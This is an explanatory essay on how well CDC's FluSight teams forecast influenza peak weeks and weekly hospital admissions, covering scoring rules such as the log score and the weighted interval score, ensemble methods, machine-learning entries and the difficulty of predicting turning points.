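In CDC's forecasting challenges, most teams predicted the peak week poorly until it was a few weeks away, and often until it had passed. CDC has run the challenges, now called FluSight, every winter since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when there was too little influenza to forecast, according to its *About Flu Forecasting*. The challenges are a harder test than one group's results because many teams forecast the same outcome before anyone knew it.

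### The first challenge

The CDC announced the first challenge in November 2013, with a prize of $75,000. Teams had to forecast when the national season would start and peak, how high ILI would go and how long the season would last. They also had to use some digital data, such as Twitter posts or Google searches. Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues (2016) report that nine teams completed the challenge, with 13 sets of forecasts. Five teams used statistical methods and four used epidemic models.

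The peak was the week with the highest share of visits for ILI, which turned out to be week 52.

| Forecast date | Latest week of data | Median predicted peak | Forecasts within one week of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2 | 46 | 5 | 1 of 13 |
| Dec 19 | 49 | 3 | 2 of 13 |
| Jan 2 | 51 | 3 | 2 of 13 |
| Jan 16 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 13 |
| Jan 30 | 3 | 52 | 11 of 13 |
| Mar 27 | 11 | 52 | 12 of 13 |

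(The paper's text gives week 2, not week 3, as the median on December 19.)

No more than two forecasts were accurate before the data for week 52 came out. Thirteen random picks from 15 plausible weeks would have done about as well, with two or three landing within a week of the peak. Even on January 16, with data for week 52 and the week after it, fewer than half of the forecasts were accurate. The median forecast also kept moving earlier, from week 5 to week 52, which is the kind of predictable revision that Nordhaus warned about.

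Three judges chose the winner, awarding up to 65 points for accuracy, timeliness and reliability, 25 for methodology and 10 for geographic scope, plus up to 50 bonus points for regional forecasts. Jeffrey Shaman's team at Columbia won. Because so many points were for other things, the prize is weak evidence that his team was best at predicting the peak week.

### Scoring a probability

After the first winter, the CDC required teams to give a probability to every possible week and scored them with the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. A forecast that gave the right week 50% scores −0.69, one that gave it 10% scores −2.30, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The CDC averages a team's scores and converts the average back into a probability, which it calls forecast skill. *Aggregating forecasts of multiple respiratory pathogens* describes a forecast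 with a log score of −0.5 as correct about 61% of the time and one with a score of −1.0 as correct 37% of the time.

From 2015–16, CDC also gave credit for the neighboring weeks. If the peak comes in week i, the score is

S = ln(pᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁)

*Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy* (2017) gives the example of a forecast with 10% on week 19, 30% on week 20 and 20% on week 21. If the peak comes in week 20, the score is ln(0.6) = −0.51, because the probabilities for the weeks just before and after the peak also count. CDC introduced this one-week tolerance to make scores less sensitive to data revisions, and it also waited until July to finalize the observed values.

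The CDC set −10 as the lowest possible score and gave it to any missing forecast. If a team gives the right three weeks 50% in 24 forecasts and 0% in one, for example, its skill drops from 50% to 34%. In 2015–16, one model entered the challenge only in week 4, and its skill for the national peak week was 0.2%.

### The flaw in the three-week score

Johannes Bracher, a statistician then at the University of Zurich, pointed out that the three-week score rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes the peak has a 25% chance of coming in week 3, 50% in week 4 and 25% in week 5. If the forecaster reports this and the peak comes in week 4, all three weeks count and the score is ln(1) = 0. If it comes in week 3 or 5, only 75% counts and the score is ln(0.75) = −0.29. That happens half the time, so the expected score is −0.14.

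Now suppose the forecaster claims to be certain of week 4. Whichever of the three weeks has the peak, week 4 is within one week of it, so the score is always 0.

| Submitted forecast | Expected score, three weeks count | Expected score, only the exact week counts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 25%, 50%, 25% | −0.14 | −1.04 |
| Exaggerated: 0%, 100%, 0% | 0 | −5 |

Under the ordinary log score, which counts only the exact week, the exaggeration does badly because it scores −10 half the time. A score is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. The ordinary log score is proper, unlike the three-week version.

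Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, explains the general reason. Replace each week's probability with the average of itself and its two neighbors, which blurs the forecast:

p̃ₜ = (pₜ₋₁ + pₜ + pₜ₊₁) / 3

The three-week score of a forecast equals ln 3 plus the ordinary log score of its blurred version, in which each week's probability is averaged with those of the two neighbouring weeks. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by submitting a forecast sharper than their beliefs, so that the blurred version matches what they believe.

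For example, the 25/50/25 forecast is the best submission for a forecaster who believes the peak could come in any of five weeks, with probabilities of 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/12. Submitting 25/50/25 instead of those probabilities raises the expected score from −0.45 to −0.38. But a hospital reading it would think the peak could not come in the first or last of those weeks, when the forecaster thinks there is a one-in-six chance that it will.

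If a forecaster's probabilities for five consecutive weeks are 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the submission with the best expected score puts 50% on the second week, 50% on the fourth and nothing on the third, which the forecaster considers most likely.

Bracher also altered real forecasts from Los Alamos National Laboratory for the 2016–17 season. This raised the average national score for the peak week from −0.48 to −0.43, and so the skill from 62% to 65%, without any new information about influenza. The gain is small compared with the differences between winters described below. It probably did not distort the challenges' broad findings, but it could easily have changed the ranking of two similar teams.

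Bracher strongly doubted that anyone had gamed the score on purpose. He worried that teams, which often tune their models to the contest's score, could exaggerate without noticing.

In *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*, Reich and seven co-authors, two of them from CDC, replied that the three-week score is useful because a health official can understand "the forecast gave 60% to the right week or the ones next to it" and may not care about the exact week. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* states that the FluSight Network, a consortium of teams, did not modify its forecasts to exploit the score. Most of the network's individual models used the proper score for tuning, but its combined models used the three-week version.

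Bracher suggested ranking teams with a proper score and reporting the easier number alongside it, which would satisfy both sides. CDC moved in that direction by counting only the exact bin from the 2019–20 season, a change that Turtle and colleagues attribute to Bracher's work and the reply. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* notes that the floor of −10 also makes the log score improper, but a forecaster gains from it only by rounding very small probabilities down to zero.

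### Predicting a peak without a model of transmission

Many FluSight teams assume that the current winter will resemble some past winters more than others, and use each new observation to work out which. Their methods don't track susceptible people, estimate reproductive numbers or use Kalman filters.

In the invented example below, a forecaster starts with four past seasons and gives each the same weight. ILI then comes in at 3.0% in week 50 and 3.0% again in week 51. After each observation, the forecaster multiplies a season's weight by

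exp(−(observed − past)² / 2σ²)

and rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Here σ, the typical difference between similar seasons, is 0.5 percentage points.

| Past season's peak | Its ILI in week 50 | Its ILI in week 51 | Starting weight | Weight after week 50 | Weight after week 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 52 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 25% | 52% | 15% |
| Week 2 | 2.6% | 2.9% | 25% | 38% | 80% |
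| Week 5 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 25% | 7% | 4% |
| Week 7 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 25% | 3% | 1% |

The most probable peak moves from week 52 to week 2 in a single update because ILI did not jump in week 51 as it had in the early season. Here, slow growth resembles past winters that peaked late. The filter in the Columbia model would usually respond to slow growth by moving the predicted peak earlier, so two competent forecasters can move their predictions in opposite directions on the same Friday in response to the same number.

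Forecasts that match the current season to whole past seasons have few to draw on, since CDC's current ILI system only began in 1997–98. If no past season looked like this one, the method has no good match. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, by Brooks and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, uses week-to-week changes instead of entire curves. The procedure starts from the latest ILI figure and looks up how much ILI changed over the following week in past seasons, giving more weight to situations like the present one. It draws one of those changes at random, adds it to the latest figure, and repeats the step from the new value until the season ends.

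Each pass produces one possible winter with its own peak. If 300 out of 1,000 simulated winters peak in week 5, the forecast gives week 5 a probability of 30%. A simulated winter can combine December from one past season with January from another, so the method can produce a season that has never happened. The simulated winters include the bump in ILI around Christmas because it is in the past data. CDC ranked the group's system, which combined this method with several others, as the most accurate of the 14 entries in 2015–16.

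Forecasters can also combine several models by averaging the probabilities that each gives to a week, with more weight on some than on others:

P(week) = w₁P₁(week) + w₂P₂(week) + …

Stacking means choosing the weights that would have produced the best scores in past seasons. If one model gave the right weeks 30% in one winter and 5% in the next, while another gave them 10% and 20%, their skills would be 12% and 14%. An equal mixture gives the right weeks 20% and 12.5%, for a skill of 15.8%. The best possible weights (42% and 58%) raise this only to 15.9%. Most of the gain comes from mixing the models rather than from fine-tuning the weights, because the mixture doesn't give the right week a very low probability in either winter.

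In *Prediction of infectious disease epidemics via weighted density ensembles*, Ray and Reich combined three statistical models, chose the weights using 14 seasons and tested the combinations on the next five. These scored about as well as the best single model and were more consistent from one season to the next. That consistency matters to a health department, which cannot know in advance which model will forecast best that year. Ray and Reich used only final ILI figures, so forecasting in real time would have been harder.

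### Why the results differ so much

CDC's second and third challenges covered opposite kinds of winter. In *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (2019), McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues scored both the same way, giving credit only for the exact week. The table gives the forecasts' skill for the national peak week.

| | 2014–15 (peak in week 52) | 2015–16 (peak in week 10) |
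|---|---|---|
| Median team | 25% | 2% |
| Best team | 49% | 6% |

The tenfold drop in peak-week skill in 2015–16 was probably due to that season's unusually late peak, because forecasts that rely on past winters give a low probability to a peak in early March. Forecasters' skill at predicting ILI one to four weeks ahead improved over the same period. McGowan and colleagues also found that peak-week forecasts were less accurate in regions where the peak came later.

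An early peak also raises the average skill, even if the forecaster is no better, because more of the scored weeks come after it. Suppose a forecaster gives the right weeks 10% before the peak and 90% afterward in every season. CDC's national scoring window for 2015–16 had 25 weeks, from week 42 to week 14. If the peak came in week 52, 14 of the 25 forecasts would come after it and the skill would be 34%. If it came in week 10, only four would come after it and the skill would be 14%.

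This is the main reason to be wary of any single figure for peak-week skill. A reader who wants to know whether forecasts are useful in December needs the scores for forecasts made that month.

The three-week scores for 2015–16 were not much kinder. Eleven teams submitted 14 models that season, and these are their results for the national peak week:

| Forecast | Skill |
|---|---|
| Best model | 20% |
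| CDC's simple average of all the models | 13% |
| Equal probability on every week from 40 to 20 | 9% |
| Historical average | 5% |
| Median model | 3% |

The third row is not in the paper. It is the score for a forecast that spreads the probability evenly over 33 weeks, three of which count as correct. That forecast, made in October and never updated, would have beaten ten of the 14 models and the historical average. It would do poorly in a winter with a normal peak, but the log score heavily penalizes confidence in the wrong weeks, and many of the models had been confident.

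Three of the entries corrected epidemic models with ensemble filters, the approach behind the 2012–13 city forecasts. Their skills were 0.3%, 1.5% and 3.1%, all below the historical average. Statistical models generally did significantly better than transmission models on the peak week that season. They also generally forecast ILI better between week 50 and week 1, when it usually rises and then dips for reasons that have little to do with transmission. A filter can easily fit the dip after New Year as the end of the outbreak. The choice of target may have hurt the method's results more than its equations did, since the 2012–13 group had forecast ILI+ rather than ILI.

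Combinations of models again did better than single ones, and returning teams did better than new ones. Data from sources other than CDC's ILI system, such as Twitter and Wikipedia, made no significant difference to peak-week forecasts. These results cover only one winter, and McGowan and colleagues caution that the entries do not represent every way of building such models.

In week 6, a month before the national peak in week 10, no model gave the correct peak week a probability above 50%, but in week 10, 36% of models did. Skill for the seasonal targets generally began to improve substantially two to four weeks before the event being forecast, and improved noticeably once it had passed.

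McGowan and colleagues argue that accurate late forecasts are still useful, because incomplete surveillance data can leave officials unsure whether the peak has passed, as happened in January 2026. Such a forecast helps a hospital decide when to stand down, but it comes too late to help it decide when to prepare.

Results over several seasons look better. Reich and colleagues found that more than half of their 22 models consistently beat the historical baseline on the timing and size of the peak, over seven seasons and all regions. In 2015–16, only six of the 14 models beat the historical average on the national peak week. One odd winter matters less over seven seasons. The teams also forecast many of the earlier seasons after the fact, with models they built knowing roughly what those winters looked like. Beating the baseline is also a low bar, since its skill can be as low as 5%.

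The FluSight Network then tested its combined model in real time in CDC's 2017–18 challenge, where it came second overall. The model stacked 21 component models, with weights based on past seasons. On average, it scored better than each of its components and better than CDC's simple average of all submissions. This is good evidence for combining models, because the network fixed its method before the season. It is weaker evidence about the peak week, because the overall ranking combines seven targets, four of which are ILI levels one to four weeks ahead.

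In Reed's *Flu Forecasters Predict This Year's Season to Peak Early*, an article in *The Scientist*, Matthew Biggerstaff of CDC said that the fall forecasts for one early season "were just matching historic trends". By mid-December, there were good signals that the season would be early. This fits the results above fairly well, as a forecast made in October or November is mostly a summary of past winters.

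### The peak week after the move to hospital admissions

In 2015–16, CDC considered the peak week a practical target for planning, according to CDC's *Forecast Targets*. The challenge first covered the nation and ten regions, then added states in a pilot that began in 2017–18, according to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*.

In 2021–22, CDC switched FluSight to laboratory-confirmed hospital admissions and dropped the peak week from the main exercise. In 2023–24, teams could choose between forecasting weekly admissions and forecasting the direction of the trend, according to *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* scored only the forecasts of weekly admissions.

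CDC had brought back the peak week as a target by 2025–26, and probably a year earlier. The 2025–26 rules define it as the week with the most admissions "during the 2024-2025 season", apparently a phrase that CDC forgot to update. CDC ranked it below weekly admissions, emergency department visits and the direction of the trend. Only the height of the peak ranked lower, and every target was optional. CDC had also stopped scoring ties. In 2015–16, when ILI in one region reached the same maximum in weeks 8 and 11, it had accepted either week as correct.

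CDC has not explained why these rules give peak week a low priority, but the poor record of forecasts made before the peak would be reason enough. Hospital data make the problem harder for statistical methods, because the series CDC uses goes back only to 2020–21, a winter with almost no influenza. A forecaster reweighting past seasons had nearly two decades of ILI data in 2015–16, but only four useful winters of admissions data by the fall of 2025.

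CDC does not appear to have published an evaluation of the new peak-week forecasts for 2024–25 or 2025–26. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten seasons up to 2024–25. They found that CDC's combined forecast was among the best every year, that statistical models generally did better in the ILI seasons, and that no type of model had a consistent advantage in the hospital seasons. They scored the hospital seasons with the weighted interval score, which suits counts of admissions but does not apply to a set of probabilities for different weeks.

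Participation in FluSight has kept growing. About 30 teams contributed each week in 2025–26, according to CDC. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) reports that 43 groups contributed 53 forecasts to the combined forecast on December 2, 2026. The forecasts on that page end with the week of December 13–19 and don't include a date for the peak.

### A public forecast of the 2025–26 peak

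Forecasters at Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, published monthly updates on the 2025–26 season. In October, they thought that influenza, COVID-19 and RSV would each most likely peak in the week of January 4, with a 30% chance that influenza would peak in February or March (*Respiratory Outlook Update October 2025*, 2025).

Influenza hospitalization rates peaked at 13.3 per 100,000 people in the week ending December 27 (week 52), according to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*. The October forecast had predicted the week of January 4, which was two weeks later because 2025 had a week 53. It therefore missed the one-week tolerance by a week. COVID-19 peaked one week before its predicted week, and RSV peaked six weeks after its own.

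The accuracy of the October influenza forecast depends on the measure, even among hospital data, though the error was small either way. FluSight uses national counts of hospital admissions, which were still rising in week 53 according to first reports. Unless later corrections moved the peak earlier, it came in week 53 or later by that count. If it came in week 53, the forecast was within a week of it.

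A forecast that came close in one winter is little evidence of skill. A forecaster would also get roughly early January by averaging the December peaks of recent years and the February peaks of earlier ones, and October's data contained almost nothing about the coming outbreak.

On January 8, nearly two weeks after the peak week had ended, Metaculus forecasters expected the season's highest hospitalization rate to be 10.7 per 100,000, according to Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update January 2026* (2026). In CDC's later figures, the rate had already reached 13.3 by then. The forecast was a fifth too low, probably because the figures available on January 8 were incomplete. By February 27, Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update February 2026* (2026) treated the influenza peak as over.

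## How good are forecasts one to four weeks ahead, and what do they say about the peak?

CDC's combined forecast of weekly hospital admissions beat a forecast of no change in all four seasons from 2021–22 to 2024–25, but it did worst when admissions were changing fast. Teams forecast admissions for the four weeks after the latest official data, meaning the current week and the next three.

### Scoring a range

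For each week, a team submits 23 quantiles, according to *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025). These are a median and the two ends of 11 prediction intervals. Johannes Bracher, the critic of the three-week score, and three colleagues proposed the weighted interval score (WIS) for such forecasts in 2021. It starts from a score for a single interval, which *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) writes out in full. If the interval runs from L to U and the outcome is y, then

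IS = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

Here α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the interval, so it is 0.2 for an 80% interval.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% interval of 10,000 to 20,000 admissions. If hospitals admit 15,000 people, the score is the width of the interval, 10,000. If they admit 22,000, the interval misses by 2,000 and the score is 10,000 + 10 × 2,000 = 30,000. A wider interval of 8,000 to 23,000 would score 15,000 in both cases. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the narrower interval has the better expected score only when the chance of 22,000 admissions is less than one in four.

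The WIS combines K such intervals with the error of the median, m, using the weights in *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025):

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

With a median of 14,000 and only the 80% interval above, an outcome of 22,000 gives a WIS of (4,000 + 3,000)/1.5, or about 4,700. An outcome of 15,000 gives (500 + 1,000)/1.5 = 1,000. The score is in admissions, lower is better, and unlike the three-week score, it is proper. If a forecaster puts all 23 quantiles on one number, the WIS equals the distance between that number and the outcome, so the score works like an average miss that also rewards forecasters for stating their uncertainty accurately.

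CDC judges a model's WIS by comparing it with that of a baseline. The baseline repeats the latest figure as its median and sets the width of its intervals from past week-to-week changes. Relative WIS is the model's score divided by the baseline's, so 0.8 means the model's score is one-fifth lower.

When forecasts are scored on raw counts, large states and busy weeks dominate the results. A 20% miss is an error of 1,000 admissions in a state that has 5,000 and ten in a state that has 50. CDC therefore scored the logarithms of the counts in its evaluation of the 2023–24 season, which gives those two misses the same weight.

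Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. For 95% intervals it should be about 95%, and lower coverage means the forecaster was overconfident.

### The record from 2021–22 to 2024–25

*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis et al., 2024) covers the first two seasons of hospital forecasts. Six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. Both totals include CDC's combined forecast and the baseline itself. The combined forecast ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second, with relative scores of 0.82 and 0.77. Its main strength was consistency across states and territories, as it did at least as well as the baseline in 47 of 52 in the first season and in all 52 in the second, more than any single model. Only Carnegie Mellon's entry outscored it in both seasons.

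Skill fell as the forecasts reached further ahead. In 2022–23, the combined forecast's 95% intervals contained the outcome 86% of the time one week ahead and 78% of the time four weeks ahead. Nearly all the models produced intervals that were too narrow, perhaps because the hospital series was new.

Forecasts were better the next season. In 2023–24, CDC's combined forecast beat 27 of the 28 models in the evaluation, and only nine of the contributed models did worse than the baseline.

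Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, scored the combined forecast over three seasons. The table gives their national results, averaged over all four weeks of each forecast. The relative score is the second column divided by the third.

| Season | WIS, combined forecast | WIS, baseline | Relative WIS | Average miss of the median | 95% coverage |
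|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 2,590 | 3,716 | 0.70 | 3,931 | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 1,804 | 2,454 | 0.74 | 2,890 | 91% |
| 2024–25 | 2,828 | 5,025 | 0.56 | 4,103 | 92% |

The combined forecast did best against the baseline in 2024–25, when repeating the latest figure worked especially poorly. Weekly admissions rose above 50,000 that season and peaked twice, several weeks apart, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*. Frutos and colleagues needed six weeks of earlier forecasts before they could start their comparison, so the row for 2022–23 omits most of that season's steep rise and probably makes the forecast look better than it was.

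The combined forecast's rank depends on the scoring method. CDC placed it second in 2023–24, using logarithms and leaving out the national forecasts. Lemaitre and Lessler (2026), in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, added up raw scores and placed it eighth of 33 that season and 20th of 43 in 2024–25. Hines and colleagues found it among the best every year, using logarithms for the hospital seasons. A large state's peak weeks count for far more in a raw total, so the combined forecast may do well in most places and weeks but rank lower where the numbers are largest.

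### Machine learning

Models that use machine learning have moved from the middle of the rankings to the top. In 2022–23, the best model simulated transmission, and the highest-ranked model with a machine-learning component came fourth. In 2023–24, the only model to beat CDC's combined forecast was UMass-flusion, which combines machine-learning and statistical models trained on several sources of influenza data.

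Lemaitre and Lessler's Influpaint uses the method behind image generators. It represents a flu season as a picture, with weeks along one side, states along the other and admissions as the brightness of each point. The model learns to turn random noise into plausible seasons. To forecast, it keeps the weeks already observed and fills in the rest. Only 20 real seasons were available for training, so Lemaitre and Lessler added 1,240 simulated ones. A mix of 30% real and 70% simulated data worked best. Scores were about 12% worse with simulations alone and about 9% worse with real data alone.

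Judged by raw WIS on forecasts submitted in real time, Influpaint ranked 24th of 27 in 2023–24 and first of 36 in 2024–25. But in 2024–25 its 50% intervals contained the outcome only 15% of the time, and its 90% intervals only 53% of the time. It ranked first because its central forecasts were close, but on relative WIS it came 11th. Delphi's *season summary 2025* names a different model, PSI-PROF, as the season's best, with an average WIS of 128.6 against 140.8 for the combined forecast. The two rankings presumably cover different sets of forecasts, so ranking first in a single season is weak evidence that a model is the best.

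In 2025–26, a forecast that Google built with AI topped the real-time leader boards for all three diseases it covered, according to *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026). The system uses language models to write forecasting programs, scores the programs, and searches for better versions. CDC does not appear to have published a full evaluation of that season by early December 2026.

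An earlier test of Google's system shows why forecasts need to be tested in real time. Google's researchers had reported that it beat the combined COVID-19 forecast for 2024–25 by 11%, but they ran the test afterward with corrected data. Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest figure at the time of the forecast was later corrected. Google's forecasts and the combined one scored the same where that figure changed by 1% or less, but Google's scored 31% better where it changed by more than a quarter. Nearly the whole advantage came from having the corrections in advance. Influpaint beat CDC's combined forecast in both seasons tested, but those tests were also run after the fact, and Lemaitre and Lessler acknowledge that they have the same weakness.

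### Why errors gather at turning points

The combined forecast performed worst in the fall of 2022, when admissions climbed steeply to an early peak. The weekly coverage of its 95% intervals, meaning the share that contained the outcome, fell as low as 29% for forecasts one week ahead and 15% for forecasts four weeks ahead. In 2023–24, coverage was lowest for December 30, the week of the national peak. In February 2026, CDC noted that accuracy had again declined during rapid changes that season.

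One cause is that when admissions are changing quickly, a small error in timing produces a large error in the forecast. Suppose weekly admissions are 20,000 and have been rising by half each week. If the rise has just ended but a forecaster expects one more week of it, the forecast will be 10,000 too high. If admissions were changing by 5% a week, the same timing error would make the forecast wrong by only 1,000.

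CDC combines the models by taking the median of their values at each quantile, which can make this worse. Suppose six models forecast next week's admissions, and three think the peak has passed while three expect more growth. Their central forecasts are 16,000, 18,000, 20,000, 30,000, 33,000 and 36,000, each with a 95% interval extending 4,000 either side. The median of the lower ends is 21,000 and the median of the upper ends is 29,000, so the combined interval contains none of the six central forecasts. The effect should be milder with about 30 models whose forecasts are more spread out, but it works in the same direction. Mathis and colleagues observe that combined forecasts tend to be too low during steep rises and too high during steep falls, especially when the timing of the peak is in doubt.

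A model can also rely too heavily on past seasons. Delphi found that its own models and other teams' good ones predicted the 2024–25 downturn far too early. That season was higher and longer than the ones the models were trained on.

Delphi also reports that all the models scored about twice as badly around the peak as before or after it. I would not make much of the factor of two. Delphi defined the peak period as the weeks from the first to the last in which a state's admissions were at least half their maximum. Admissions are much higher in those weeks, so the same percentage error gives a much worse score. The low coverage and the premature downturns are better evidence that peaks are hard to forecast.

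### Can anyone predict the turn?

Castro, Ares and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody can calculate with certainty when a growing epidemic will start to decline, and the record since then supports them. Thirty teams with different methods and years of practice still miss the same turning points, and Mathis and colleagues note that it has been difficult to predict which models will do well around them.

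Frutos and colleagues tested giving more weight to the models that had scored best in the previous two, four or six weeks. At least one weighted version beat CDC's plain median every season, but no single version did so reliably. Weights based on six weeks of scores improved the forecasts in 2022–23 and 2023–24 but made them worse in 2024–25, when hospital admissions changed direction more than once. Weighted averages, rather than weighted medians, scored best nationally in 2024–25, but in 2022–23 they had scored 2.3 to 3.6 times worse than the plain median. Frutos and colleagues concluded that the plain median may be the better choice until one of the alternatives proves consistent.

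A forecaster who cannot tell when admissions will peak can show that uncertainty with a wider interval. The six models' combined interval of 21,000 to 29,000 would have an interval score of 128,000 if admissions were 18,000 and 168,000 if they were 33,000 (lower is better). With α at 0.05, the score is the interval's width plus 40 for each admission by which the outcome falls outside it. An interval of 12,000 to 40,000, the full span of the six models, would score 28,000 in both cases. It would not show whether the peak had passed, but it would stop a hospital from planning for 25,000, a number that none of the models predicted.

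Limits on predictability therefore justify a wide interval, but not one that misses 71% of the time. There is some evidence that forecasters could have done better with what they knew in the fall of 2022. From October to January, only one entry, which relied on human judgment, kept the coverage of its 95% intervals above 80%. However, it submitted too few forecasts to be ranked, and its result in a single season could have been luck.

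Another response is to forecast something easier, the direction and rough size of the change in admissions. Since 2022–23, CDC has also collected probabilities of a large increase, an increase, stability, a decrease or a large decrease. Mathis and colleagues thought these probabilities might preserve information at turning points that a combined range loses. In the six-model example, a 50% chance of an increase and a 50% chance of a decrease would describe the models' disagreement exactly.

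### What a weekly range reveals about the peak

On February 11, 2026, CDC's combined forecast put national flu hospital admissions for the week ending February 28 at between 4,100 and 24,000, a nearly sixfold range. One reason for the uncertainty was that a late wave of influenza B could have slowed the decline in admissions. CDC reported that influenza B made up 45% of positive tests at clinical laboratories in the week ending February 14, compared with 12% over the season to date.

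Although the range was wide, a new high by the end of February was unlikely. Even 24,000 admissions, the top of the range, would have been far below the nearly 40,000 first reported for the week ending January 3. The forecast did not cover March, though, and in 2024–25 a forecast of the same length made at the first peak could have ended before the second, higher one.

Before a peak, the weekly range is much less helpful. On December 2, 2026, CDC's combined forecast gave 14,200 to 53,300 admissions for the week ending December 19. The low end is about half the peak of 2022–23, and the high end is around the peak of 2024–25. Admissions could rise further or decline after reaching either level.

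Better ranges would not entirely solve this, because separate forecasts for each week do not determine which week is highest. Suppose the figure for week 1, the current week, is 150. Week 2 is equally likely to be 100 or 200, and week 3 is equally likely to be 100 or 210. Week 2 is the peak only if it is 200 and week 3 is 100, and the probability of that depends on how the two weeks' figures are correlated.

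| How weeks 2 and 3 are linked | Week 1 is the peak | Week 2 is the peak | Week 3 is the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high or both low | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| One high, the other low | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three rows have the same forecast for each week, so they would also have the same WIS. A team could forecast each week perfectly and still be completely wrong about the chance that the peak comes next week.

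A chart of weekly medians can mislead in another way. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely over the next five weeks, with admissions in thousands:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early peak | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Middle peak | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Late peak | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Weekly median | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Every outcome peaks sharply at 30,000, but the line of medians stays flat at 20,000. A hospital that read the line as a likely course would expect three moderately busy weeks, when it faces one very busy week at an unknown date.

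### Whole paths

To forecast the peak week, forecasters can predict complete paths from week to week and count how many peak in each week. They can do this with the Columbia model's 200 runs or the Carnegie Mellon method's simulated winters. Influpaint generates 512 paths, and early in a season some of them rise over the following three weeks while others fall, which a single median would hide.

Paths describe the peak well only if their weeks are linked as they are in real epidemics, where a high week usually follows another high week. If a team draws each week's value separately from its weekly forecast, it gets the result in the middle row of the first table whatever the epidemic is doing. Paths also need realistic links between places. States rose and fell together less in seasons that Influpaint generated from scratch than in the real seasons of 2023–24 and 2024–25, with an average correlation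 between states of 0.65 compared with 0.83. Adding up such paths across states would probably make the national peak look too low and too spread out.

Under the 2025–26 FluSight rules, teams could submit week-by-week paths for hospital admissions alongside their quantile forecasts. CDC asked for exactly 100 paths per place, with a shared label linking the weeks of each path, and told teams not to make them by sampling from their quantile forecasts. With 100 paths, the estimate of a true 25% probability typically falls between 21% and 29%, which is precise enough for most decisions.

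These paths cover only the current week and the next three. They can show the chance that admissions will exceed the season's high so far within that time, which is what a hospital needs to know when it considers standing down. They cannot give the season's peak week unless the peak is certain to fall within those four weeks or has already passed. For the peak week, CDC relies on the separate peak-week probabilities, and its rules do not require a team's probabilities to agree with that team's paths.
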